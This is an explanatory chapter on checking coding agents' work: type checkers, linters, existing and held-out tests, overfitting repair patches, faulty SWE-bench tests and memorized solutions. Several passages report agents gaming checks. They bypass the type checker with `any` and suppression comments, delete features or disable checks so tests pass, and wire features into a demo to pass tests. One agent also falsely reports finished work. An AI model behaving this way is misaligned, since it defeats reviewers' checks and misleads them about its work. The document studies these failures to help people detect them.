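Some programmers have found that type checks make an agent perform worse. Armin Ronacher, who generally favors typed languages, described this in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025). His agent would get the code running, run the type checker only at the end, and then use up much of its context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once) fixing the errors. Checking after every edit used even more context. The agent did worst with complicated types, such as those in some TypeScript libraries, and with Python, whose type checkers apply different rules. Go worked well because its types are simple and its compiler always enforces them.

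This is Ronacher's own experience with the models of 2025, and he published no measurements. Newer models may handle a long list of errors better. Still, it takes little effort to check types after each finished step instead of after each edit, and to show the agent only the errors its own change introduced.

Ronacher also got better results from plain compiler messages than from a language server, a program that gives code editors information about types and about where each name is used. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) measured how language servers affect the amount of text models process, though for searching and renaming code, not for fixing type errors. When Claude models had to find the files that needed changing, using a language server instead of text search increased that amount by 6% for Opus 4.8 and 118% for Sonnet 4.6, but reduced it by 26%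 for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three.

The language server was more useful for listing every call to a function. About a quarter of the calls that Opus listed were false when it used text search, and none were when it used the language server, but Opus found only about two thirds of the real calls either way. Text search did better at renaming, completing all the tasks, while the best language-server setup completed 83%. That setup left an old name in a comment, which Xu counted as a failure although the code would still run. Xu used only six renaming tasks and calls the study preliminary.

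### How a clean type check can mean very little

TypeScript lets a programmer turn off checking for a single value by giving it the type `any`. With `any`, the second draft of the discount function from earlier, which returned text instead of a price, passes the type check:

```typescript
function price(total: number): number {
  if (total >= 100) return "total * 0.9" as any;
  return total;
}
```

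Agents bypass the type checker more often than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all of which changed types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also used more type assertions, which make the checker treat a value as a given type without proof, and more non-null assertions, which make it assume, also without proof, that a value is never missing.

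These counts are per pull request, not per line, so part of the gap may be due to agents making larger changes. Agents also differ. GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about 2.5 times as often as it removed it.

Lee and colleagues were surprised that maintainers nevertheless accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the people's. But they also report that maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' and 2.6% of the people's. If all four figures cover the same pull requests, most of the people's had no decision yet. Among those with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's.

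### Keeping the type checker switched on

Strict settings help with some of this. TypeScript's `noImplicitAny` setting reports places where the checker would otherwise fall back on `any`. The broader `strict` setting also turns on checks for missing values, which is how TypeScript finds the fault in `largest_divisor`. However, `noImplicitAny` allows explicit uses of `any`, so an agent can satisfy it by adding more of them. A separate linter rule, `no-explicit-any`, reports those.

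On an old project, turning on every setting at once may produce thousands of errors. The team can instead use a CI script to count suppressions before and after each change, including `any`, type assertions, and comments that silence a checker, such as `@ts-ignore` in TypeScript or `# type: ignore` in Python. If the count goes up, the change fails unless the agent has given a reason, which a reviewer can read.

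An agent that fixes types may also change what the program does. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a way to detect this without tests. The TypeScript compiler removes type annotations when it produces JavaScript, so an edit that changes only the types should leave the JavaScript the same. After every edit, AgenticTyper compares the new JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference.

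Pohle tried the system on two private projects totaling 81,000 lines of code. In 20 minutes and for $25, it dealt with 633 type errors without changing how the programs ran, work that had previously taken an experienced developer a day. But the agents suppressed some of these errors with comments instead of fixing them. Pohle judged 26 of the 409 comments avoidable. The other 383 mark either bugs for a person to look at or working code that the agents could not type without changing its behavior.

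The comparison only works for edits that should not change behavior. Pohle plans to turn on `noImplicitAny` and then `strict` in later stages. Fixing `strict` errors often means changing the code itself, so the `strict` stage will need tests or manual checks.

### What linters add

Linters usually catch breaches of a project's own rules only after the team has added those rules to the linter. Wynter planted 31 faults in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most of the faults broke a project rule, such as a limit on which parts of the program may use the database code. Nine free tools, including standard linters and compilers, found only eight of the faults.

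Wynter then asked agents to repair the pull requests, with and without findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that gives the location of each fault and the goal of the repair. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the feature that the pull request added.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
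| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

CodeAssure, which Wynter's company sells, detected all 31 faults, so other checkers may help less. Nearly all the gain came from project rules. When a fault was visible from the code alone, agents working without the checker's findings repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs.

Agents often removed a fault by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable did so in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. With CodeAssure's findings but without its check for deleted files, the three models still removed features in 17 to 29 runs each. Turning that check on reduced the range to zero to seven runs.

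An agent may also treat a checker's list of errors as complete. In one pull request, CodeAssure reported only one of four broken function calls. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs with the checker, but fixed all four calls in every run without it.

General warnings about code quality seem to help less than findings about a specific broken rule. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared two ways of using a static analyzer with the same number of model calls. In one, the model revised its code in response to the warnings. In the other, it wrote several versions, and a ranking based partly on the analyzer picked one. Revision was clearly better only at reducing warnings, and a model judge rated the revised code lower for all four models tested. Revision also lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt on one set of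 exercises, but not on newer contest problems. An agent should therefore run the tests again after it clears the warnings.

The wording of a warning may matter too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play text-based games in which a program rejected invalid moves. Messages that gave the location of the mistake, the rejected value and the allowed alternatives raised the success rate by 44 points for one model and 42 for the other. Leaving out the alternatives removed most of the gain. Nobody has shown that this carries over to linters, but a team that writes its own rules can easily try it. For example, the team could replace "forbidden import" with "web pages may not import database code; use the functions in `services/` instead."

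## Running the project's existing tests, and why wrong patches pass them

Once code compiles and passes the type checker and linter, the next step is to run the project's existing tests. These are good at showing that a change has broken something, but poor at showing that it does what somebody asked for, because they predate the request. On any SWE-bench task, for instance, a patch that changes nothing passes every pass-to-pass test (one that passes both before and after the reference fix).

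Many changes by agents are checked only by the project's existing tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 1,877 merged pull requests by agents in Java and Python projects, and 1,208 of them (64%) neither added nor changed a test. This can leave necessary parts of a patch unchecked. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 6,724 agent patches that had resolved their tasks, looking for unneeded pieces. If the researchers had used only the existing tests, they would have discarded as unneeded 2,540 pieces that a fuller set of tests showed to be necessary.

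### GenProg, which kept whatever passed

The problem is older than coding agents. In the 2010s, researchers in automated program repair built tools that searched for patches by trial and error and stopped when one passed the tests. In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that one such tool, GenProg, had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair.

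GenProg has no information about what a program is for. It starts with the code, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and the tests that already pass. It then works as follows:

1. It gives each statement a weight of 1 if only failing tests run it, 0.1 if passing tests run it too, and 0 if no test does. Statements with higher weights are likelier places for an edit.
2. It creates random patches. Each edit deletes a statement, or copies one from elsewhere in the program to insert or use as a replacement.
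3. It scores each patch by the tests it passes, and the tests that failed at first count double.
4. It mixes and alters the better patches, and repeats the process until one passes every test or time runs out.

Nothing in this procedure separates a repair from any other edit that happens to pass.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the 414 patches behind GenProg's result. Only 110 produced the right output on the tests' own inputs. Many of the rest had passed because of faults in the harness, the code that runs the tests and reports the results. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code zero, not whether the image was correct. For PHP, the harness ran the test script with the patched copy of PHP, so a patch could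 break the test script itself.

Qi and colleagues then examined the 110 patches that really passed. Five were correct, and these covered two of the 105 bugs. (They also concluded that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in behavior, with nothing to repair.) Two similar tools did little better:

| Tool | Bugs reported as repaired | Bugs with a patch that really passes | Bugs with a correct patch |
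|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Qi and colleagues designed the last tool, Kali, so that it can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It still matched or beat the other three tools. Most of the other tools' patches also amounted to removing functionality. For example, 104 of GenProg's 110 passing patches had the same effect as a single deletion or early exit.

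### Why deleting code satisfies the tests

Suppose the discount function from earlier also rejects impossible totals, but the programmer has written the check slightly wrong:

```python
def price(total: float) -> float:
    if total <= 0:
        raise ValueError("invalid total")
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

Suppose `price` raises an error when the total is `<= 0`, so a customer whose gift card covers the whole order gets an error. Somebody adds a test that `price(0)` equals 0. The correct fix changes `<=` to `<`. Deleting the check also makes the test pass, but it lets negative totals through. Unless another test tries a negative total, both patches get the same result from the suite.

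Several of the real patches followed this pattern. One libtiff bug was in a check that guards against numeric overflow. A test triggered the check when it shouldn't have fired, but no test covered a case where it should fire. The tools removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run code.

A search that accepts any patch that passes the tests will tend to find such gaps, because usually far more patches pass than are correct. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite work by Long and Rinard on two later tools, where wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When those tools could consider more kinds of patch, they sometimes made fewer correct repairs, because they first found a wrong patch that passed. A human programmer with the same tests would rarely delete the overflow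 check, since people usually know what a check is for. Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite can be good enough for people but too weak to guide a search.

They also repaired the harness, added a test to expose each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none, so the stronger suite stopped the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones.

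Wrong patches also passed the tests in languages other than C and with repair tools other than GenProg. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports that only 11 of 84 test-passing patches for Java programs were correct.

### Measuring the problem with held-out tests

Researchers say a patch overfits when it fits the tests that guided it but not the behavior those tests stand for. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting using six short assignments from a beginners' C course, each with two independent test suites. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment text, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a model answer. They had GenProg repair students' faulty programs using the first suite, then ran the second on the repaired programs.

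Every patch passed all the tests GenProg had used, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches got worse when GenProg had fewer tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them, and most bugs in mature projects are in programs like this.

The students overfitted too, and the tools did not overfit significantly less than they did. The students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not what those tests were. So hiding the tests doesn't fully prevent overfitting if the author can keep submitting until they all pass.

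### Wrong patches from agents

Unlike GenProg, agents read the request and usually try to carry it out, and on SWE-bench they can't search for a patch that passes the hidden tests. When their wrong patches pass, it is usually because the agent misunderstood the request or did only part of it, and no test catches the mistake.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early manual study, compared 251 passing patches with the reference solutions. The patches came from SWE-agent running GPT-4, a leading combination at the time. Three researchers judged each patch independently and then settled their disagreements.

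| Judgment | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed other files or functions than the reference | 9 | 3.59% |
| The issue or its comments gave away the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Correct, but different from the reference | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct and more thorough than the reference | 15 | 5.98% |

The first three rows make up 31% of the patches, and Aleithan and colleagues blame weak tests for all of them. But they judged the patches by comparing code, which is easy to get wrong. In their example of a wrong patch, the issue asked for a way to go through an ordered set backwards in Django, a web framework. They counted the agent's patch as wrong because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference reverses the whole dictionary. In Python, however, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order,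 so the two patches as described would return the same items. A fix in a different file can also be correct. The 12.75% is therefore a rough estimate, and the 31% is less certain than that.

### How PatchDiff separates two patches

Running code gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines 877 patches that passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three agents from around the end of 2024.

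Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in each project, not just the few that the official grader runs. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that failed a test the reference solution passed. For example, one Django patch wrote session data in an old format, but Django's decoder for that format couldn't read the result. A test for the decoder already existed, but in a file the grader never ran.

Other faults might get past every existing test. To find them, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which tries to write a test that passes under one of two patches and fails under the other. One such test was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy wrongly rejected a point's ordinary coordinates as imaginary. The reference solution corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off.

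For each pair of patches, PatchDiff goes through these steps:

1. It compares the two patches and stops if they differ only in comments.
2. It runs the project's tests under both patches and records the chain of calls from each test to any function a patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not itself test code becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably expect something specific from it.
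3. It picks up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the changed code, and collects the source code along each chain.
4. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) the two patches and this code. The model first has to reason about how the patches affect the target, and then write a test that tells them apart. It makes ten attempts per target.
5. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and contains tests that fail under both, the model sees the results and gets up to two chances to repair the tests so that they pass with the reference.
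6. It discards any test that reaches the changed code by way of some function other than the target. It runs the rest 20 times under each patch, and keeps a test only if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

In the SymPy case, the resulting test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate. The reference patch correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates the point. The agent had disabled the check instead of fixing it, as the tools of the 2010s did.

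PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the 877 patches. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and four certainly correct. They could not judge the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify the behavior on which the two patches differed. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 did what the issue asked but broke something else, and six fixed only part of the problem. Half of the 22 passed every test the developers had written.

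Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting every unsettled patch as correct. If the unsettled patches were all wrong, the share would be about 31%. More testing would not narrow this range much, because someone would still have to decide what the issues meant.

### A patch that passed because of one convenient test

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the reference solution gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case.

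One case comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asked it to cope with missing data. The reference solution drops every row in which either value is missing. IBM's agent SWE-1.0 instead removed the missing values from each column separately. Simplified, its patch does this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
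if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("different numbers of values")
```

The project's own test blanks out both the x and y values in the same five rows. Both columns lose the same rows, so the remaining values still line up and the patch passes. Yu and colleagues' test has seven rows and blanks out only one x value. That leaves six x values and seven y values, so the patch stops with an error on data that the issue asked it to handle.

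Neither test covers a third case, which would be worse. Given the rows (1, 1), (missing, 4), (3, 9) and (4, missing), the patch would keep the x values 1, 3 and 4 and the y values 1, 4 and 9. The lengths match, so there would be no error, but the curve would go through the points (3, 4) and (4, 9), which were never in the data.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with too few tests, including 26 in SWE-bench Verified, a set that 93 developers had already screened. On these 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the existing tests (16%) failed the new ones. On the 23 such tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, 170 of 599 (28%) failed. These percentages can't be compared with the 7.8% or 11% from Wang and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues' percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests.

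The grader also parsed some test logs incorrectly. When Django printed a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next, the grader treated the description as the name. Parsing the logs correctly showed that these errors had led the grader to accept 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. After both corrections, the top two agents on the December 2024 Verified leaderboard each scored 53.6%, down from 55% and 54.2%.

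These agents are all old, and their error rates won't carry over to current ones, but the weakness in the tests remains. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes it as two gaps: tests that never run the affected code, and tests that run it but accept superficially correct behavior. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) covers 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, chose which tests to run. Even when the agent's first passing test run used the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, 28% of its patches failed the hidden tests. When it used other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40% failed.

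### Running the whole suite

The easiest improvement is to run every test in the project at least once before accepting a change. Wang and colleagues found their 68 wrong patches this way, without writing any new tests. They left out tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces, because they only wanted to measure whether the patches worked. A team maintaining the code will want those tests too.

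Running every test after each edit may take too long on a large project. While the agent is still working, a tool such as pytest-testmon can select the tests that a change affects, using a record of which code each test runs. In *PerfAgent* (2026), this cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one set of tasks and by 47% to 98% on another, and the final patches were correct more often than when the agent chose its own tests. These tools mainly track code, so they can miss tests that depend on a changed data or configuration file. The full run before merging includes those tests.

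Running the suite on the old code first also helps. It shows which tests were already failing, so the agent isn't blamed for them, and makes it easy to notice if fewer tests run after the patch. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the logs and the name and result of every test. A final "pass" alone doesn't show whether some tests were skipped or whether the scripts checked only the exit code, as happened with libtiff.

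### Checking whether any test runs the changed lines

The coverage figure for the whole project is of little use for checking a patch, because a project with 90% coverage may have no test that runs the ten lines the agent changed. The coverage report's list of changed lines that no test ran is more useful.

For the `PolyFit` patch, that list would probably have included the `raise` line. The project's test reaches the comparison of lengths, but the lengths are equal, so the `raise` line doesn't run. A reviewer who saw this could ask when it would run. It runs whenever a row lacks only one of its values, which is the situation the issue describes.

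A line can also run without any test checking its result. The tests for $50 and $200 fully cover the fifth draft of the discount function, which used `>` where it needed `>=`. Some set-ups record coverage for each test separately, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) did for Java projects. A reviewer can then look up which tests run a changed line and read what those tests compare.

### Ruling out flaky tests

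A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It can fail on a correct patch, and people who get used to ignoring it can miss a real fault. When a test fails after an agent's change, running it many times on both the old and the new code usually shows whether the change is responsible.

Finding tests that fail at random takes more than a handful of runs. Le Goues and colleagues used only tests that gave consistent results over at least 100 runs. Wang and colleagues used 20 runs, but a test that fails at random 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20. Under PatchDiff's rule, such a test would have a 46% chance of appearing to separate two patches that behave identically. Random failures don't seem to have affected the results much, since Wang and colleagues found only two invalid tests among the 77 cases they inspected, both because of inputs the program was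 never meant to accept.

Rerunning a failed test until it passes and then accepting the change is a mistake. If the test never fails on the old code but sometimes fails on the new code, the agent may have introduced a fault that depends on timing.

### What a large, mature suite achieves

A thorough test suite is very good at catching changes that damage existing features. PHP had 8,471 tests, and when Qi and colleagues ran them properly, only 29 of GenProg's 196 supposed repairs for PHP passed. Agents can also damage existing features. In a *TDAD* (2026) experiment, an agent working without extra help wrote patches for 86 of 100 SWE-bench tasks, and three of those patches failed every pass-to-pass test.

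Wang and colleagues' results give a rough estimate for well-maintained Python projects. The full test suites caught 68 wrong patches that the official grader had accepted. The hand-inspected sample suggests that another 30 to 40 wrong patches passed the full suites. The full suites therefore caught about two thirds of the wrong patches that the grader had accepted, and about 4% of the patches that passed both the grader and the full suites were still wrong. Both figures count the unsettled patches as correct, and the results are likely to be worse for projects with fewer tests.

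## Checking that the tests match the request

A team needs tests of the request itself to find out whether a change does what somebody asked for, and those tests can be wrong too.

### Four ways a test can be wrong

The shop owner's request was to "take 10% off orders of $100 or more." A test can fail to match it in four ways:

| Fault | Example of a faulty test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict | The code must contain a function named `apply_discount` | Rejects correct code that uses another name |
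| Over-wide | Orders over $200 must also get free delivery | Rejects code that does everything the owner asked |
| Too weak | The only orders tested are $50 and $200 | Accepts code that gives no discount at $100 |
| Contradictory | `price(100)` must equal 100 | Rejects correct code and accepts the faulty fifth draft |

If the owner wanted free delivery but forgot to mention it, the test that looks too broad is right and the request is incomplete. The agent can't tell whether this has happened, because it sees only the request.

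### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Three developers had checked each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for such faults, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict, in 18.8%, they checked features that the description didn't ask for, and 5.1% had other problems.

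One of the too-strict tests is for pylint, a Python linter that comes with a tool for drawing diagrams of classes. An issue asked for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The programmer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
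```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a correct patch has no function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

The example of overly broad tests comes from SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other changes.

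### How much of the benchmark is faulty

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that o3 often failed, not of the whole benchmark. Faulty tests are bound to be more common among those tasks, because a test that rejects correct work makes a model fail. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Estimates of the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark vary with what researchers count as a fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, reviewed all 500 tasks by hand and found that the issue and the pull request did not match in 68 of them (13.6%). They counted a vague issue as a mismatch only if maintainers had asked for more information or later changed the request. In 30 of the 68, the human-written fix was incomplete or introduced a bug, so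 the tests may require faulty behavior.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) got a higher figure, 23%, by having two AI models look for any reasonable fix that the tests would reject. In one Django task, the issue describes a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the field returns "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix that returned the submitted values would stop the crash but fail the test.

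Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the tasks they had flagged. They reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue, and 61% now passed. Not all of these patches are correct, because loosening a test can make it too weak. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed. Most of the passing patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one.

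### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

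The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This may be because the agents studied failed attempts, and a weak test doesn't cause failures.

One task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a test that contradicts the request. The task involves a rule that should apply when a value is *not* in a list. The original programmer mistakenly made it work like the opposite rule, and the tests included the mistake. One test checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The answer should be true because 3 is not in the list, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent has to repeat the bug to pass. Anyone who read the test's input and expected output would probably notice the mistake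 without reading Flipt's code.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In about half of these, the main fault was in the grading setup. In another 190 (26% of the benchmark), the tests and the request did not match:

| Mismatch | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require something that the request doesn't state | 141 |
| The tests are too weak | 34 |
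| The tests contradict the request | 15 |

False rejects were also more common than false accepts in Datacurve's audit, which counted wrong verdicts instead of faulty tasks.

Most repairs for unstated requirements added a short statement to the request. For example, one task told agents to use a folder's name as the name of an app. Two agents reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test required "Sample", so the repair added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. Under Dan and colleagues' rule, a request must state any new behavior that the tests check, but not how to program it.

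They tested each corrected request by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write code from the new text alone. If that code failed the tests, they did not use the correction. A team can similarly give a request to a second agent that hasn't seen the tests or the first agent's work. If its code fails, either the code is wrong or the request leaves something out, and someone should find out which. A pass is weaker evidence, because both agents may have made the same guess.

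Writing the tasks from scratch doesn't fully prevent these gaps. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of the 113 prompts in DeepSWE leave a requirement unstated, and that most of the models that passed those tasks did not meet that requirement.

### Passing a test from memory

A model can pass a test that the request doesn't determine if it has already seen the solution. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and models train on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned `edit_only` and guessed that Django had added it in version 4.1 or 4.2. (It was 4.1.)

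OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. All three could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or descriptions. When given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of that task's description and fix, including the line numbers of the change.

Memorization inflates benchmark scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that leaving out tasks with signs of memorization lowered the top ten agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, the scores fell by more than 20%. Some developers now correct for this. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out suspect tasks when it reported scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

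An agent can also pass such a test by guessing the detail from the project's conventions rather than remembering it. But on a private project, it can't have memorized the solution, so it will probably miss unstated requirements more often than its benchmark scores suggest.

### Parts of the request that no test covers

Agents may also neglect what the tests don't cover. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive table as a library that other programs could reuse. The 222 tests operated a demo page, so they could check that the table behaved correctly but not that the demo used the library.

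Ma and colleagues ran GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 other runs, the agents used the tests as they worked and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of these 11 runs, at least one major feature worked only because the agent wrote it directly into the demo. One agent built no library but reported that it had finished the job.

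To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. In one case, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In a run where the demo actually used the library, disabling the same code made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The instructions said that the result must be reusable, so a clearer request would not have helped. Before accepting a change, a reviewer should go through the request line by line and note which test covers each part. Someone has to check directly any part that no test covers.

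### Using AI models to find mismatches

Checking tasks by hand is slow. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours to review the faults that their automated audits had flagged in 200 tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen Team's judge, which checks tasks automatically by exploring each task's code and tests.

Some faults are easy to see. One request said only "do-while loop," though its tests also required two unrelated operators, and another referred readers to a private Slack channel. It is harder to tell whether a clear request matches its tests, because the judge also has to work out from the code what the tests check. In one task, the request was to fix an import error, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations. In another, the tests required a message to contain the original programmer's typo.

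On this harder question, worked examples raised the judge's score from 75 to 79 out of 100, and adding the reference solution raised it to 81, still well below its scores for clarity.

The two judges in Aggarwal and Hu's study looked only for tests that reject correct work. Together they flagged 89% of the tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict, and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. These were clear-cut cases, so the judges would probably make more mistakes on borderline ones. A person can ask the same question the judges answered: if several competent developers read only the request and each wrote a correct fix, would every fix pass?

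The SWE-Gym audit described earlier, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, ran alternative fixes and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) rejected at least one correct fix.

### Agreeing on examples before the work starts

Preventing a mismatch is easier than finding one later. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop every number that repeats (1, 3, 4). Only the person who made the request can settle which is right, even when the specification is formal.

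A team can settle such questions before the agent starts:

1. Write down the intended behavior, including what should happen at any limits.
2. Have the agent propose specific inputs and results, especially where the request has more than one reasonable meaning.
3. Have someone who knows what the request is for answer "yes," "no" or "not sure" to each.
4. Turn the confirmed examples into tests, and don't let the agent change them without asking.

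TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, automates the second and third steps. A model writes several versions of a function and several possible tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every version. It then asks the user about the test that divides the versions most evenly, and discards the versions that don't match the answer. Suppose three versions of the discount function use `>=` and two use `>`. They all charge $180 for a $200 order, so asking about that order wouldn't eliminate any of them, but asking whether a $100 order should cost $90 would eliminate either two or three. If every version contained the same mistake, no test would separate them, so people should add examples of their own.

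Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different method for each. In each task, they had to find the correct function, if there was one, among the suggestions.

| Method | Right answers | Average time | Mental effort (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read five suggestions | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
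| Judge two proposed tests first | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the results for two tests first | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. Part of the gain came from having fewer suggestions to read, because the tests usually removed one or two. The study was small, and the tasks were far shorter than an agent's usual work.

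People made more mistakes when they had to supply the results themselves. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but when participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted a 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong confirmation eliminates every correct version, so people need to be able to answer "not sure."

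### Reading decisions instead of code

On larger changes, even the tests may be too long to read. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, lists the answers and writes tests for each one. Fourteen programmers used it for one 25-minute task and ordinary Claude Code for another, with the same model behind both. Afterwards, they described from memory how their new feature behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described differed from what the code did, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers' PDFs.

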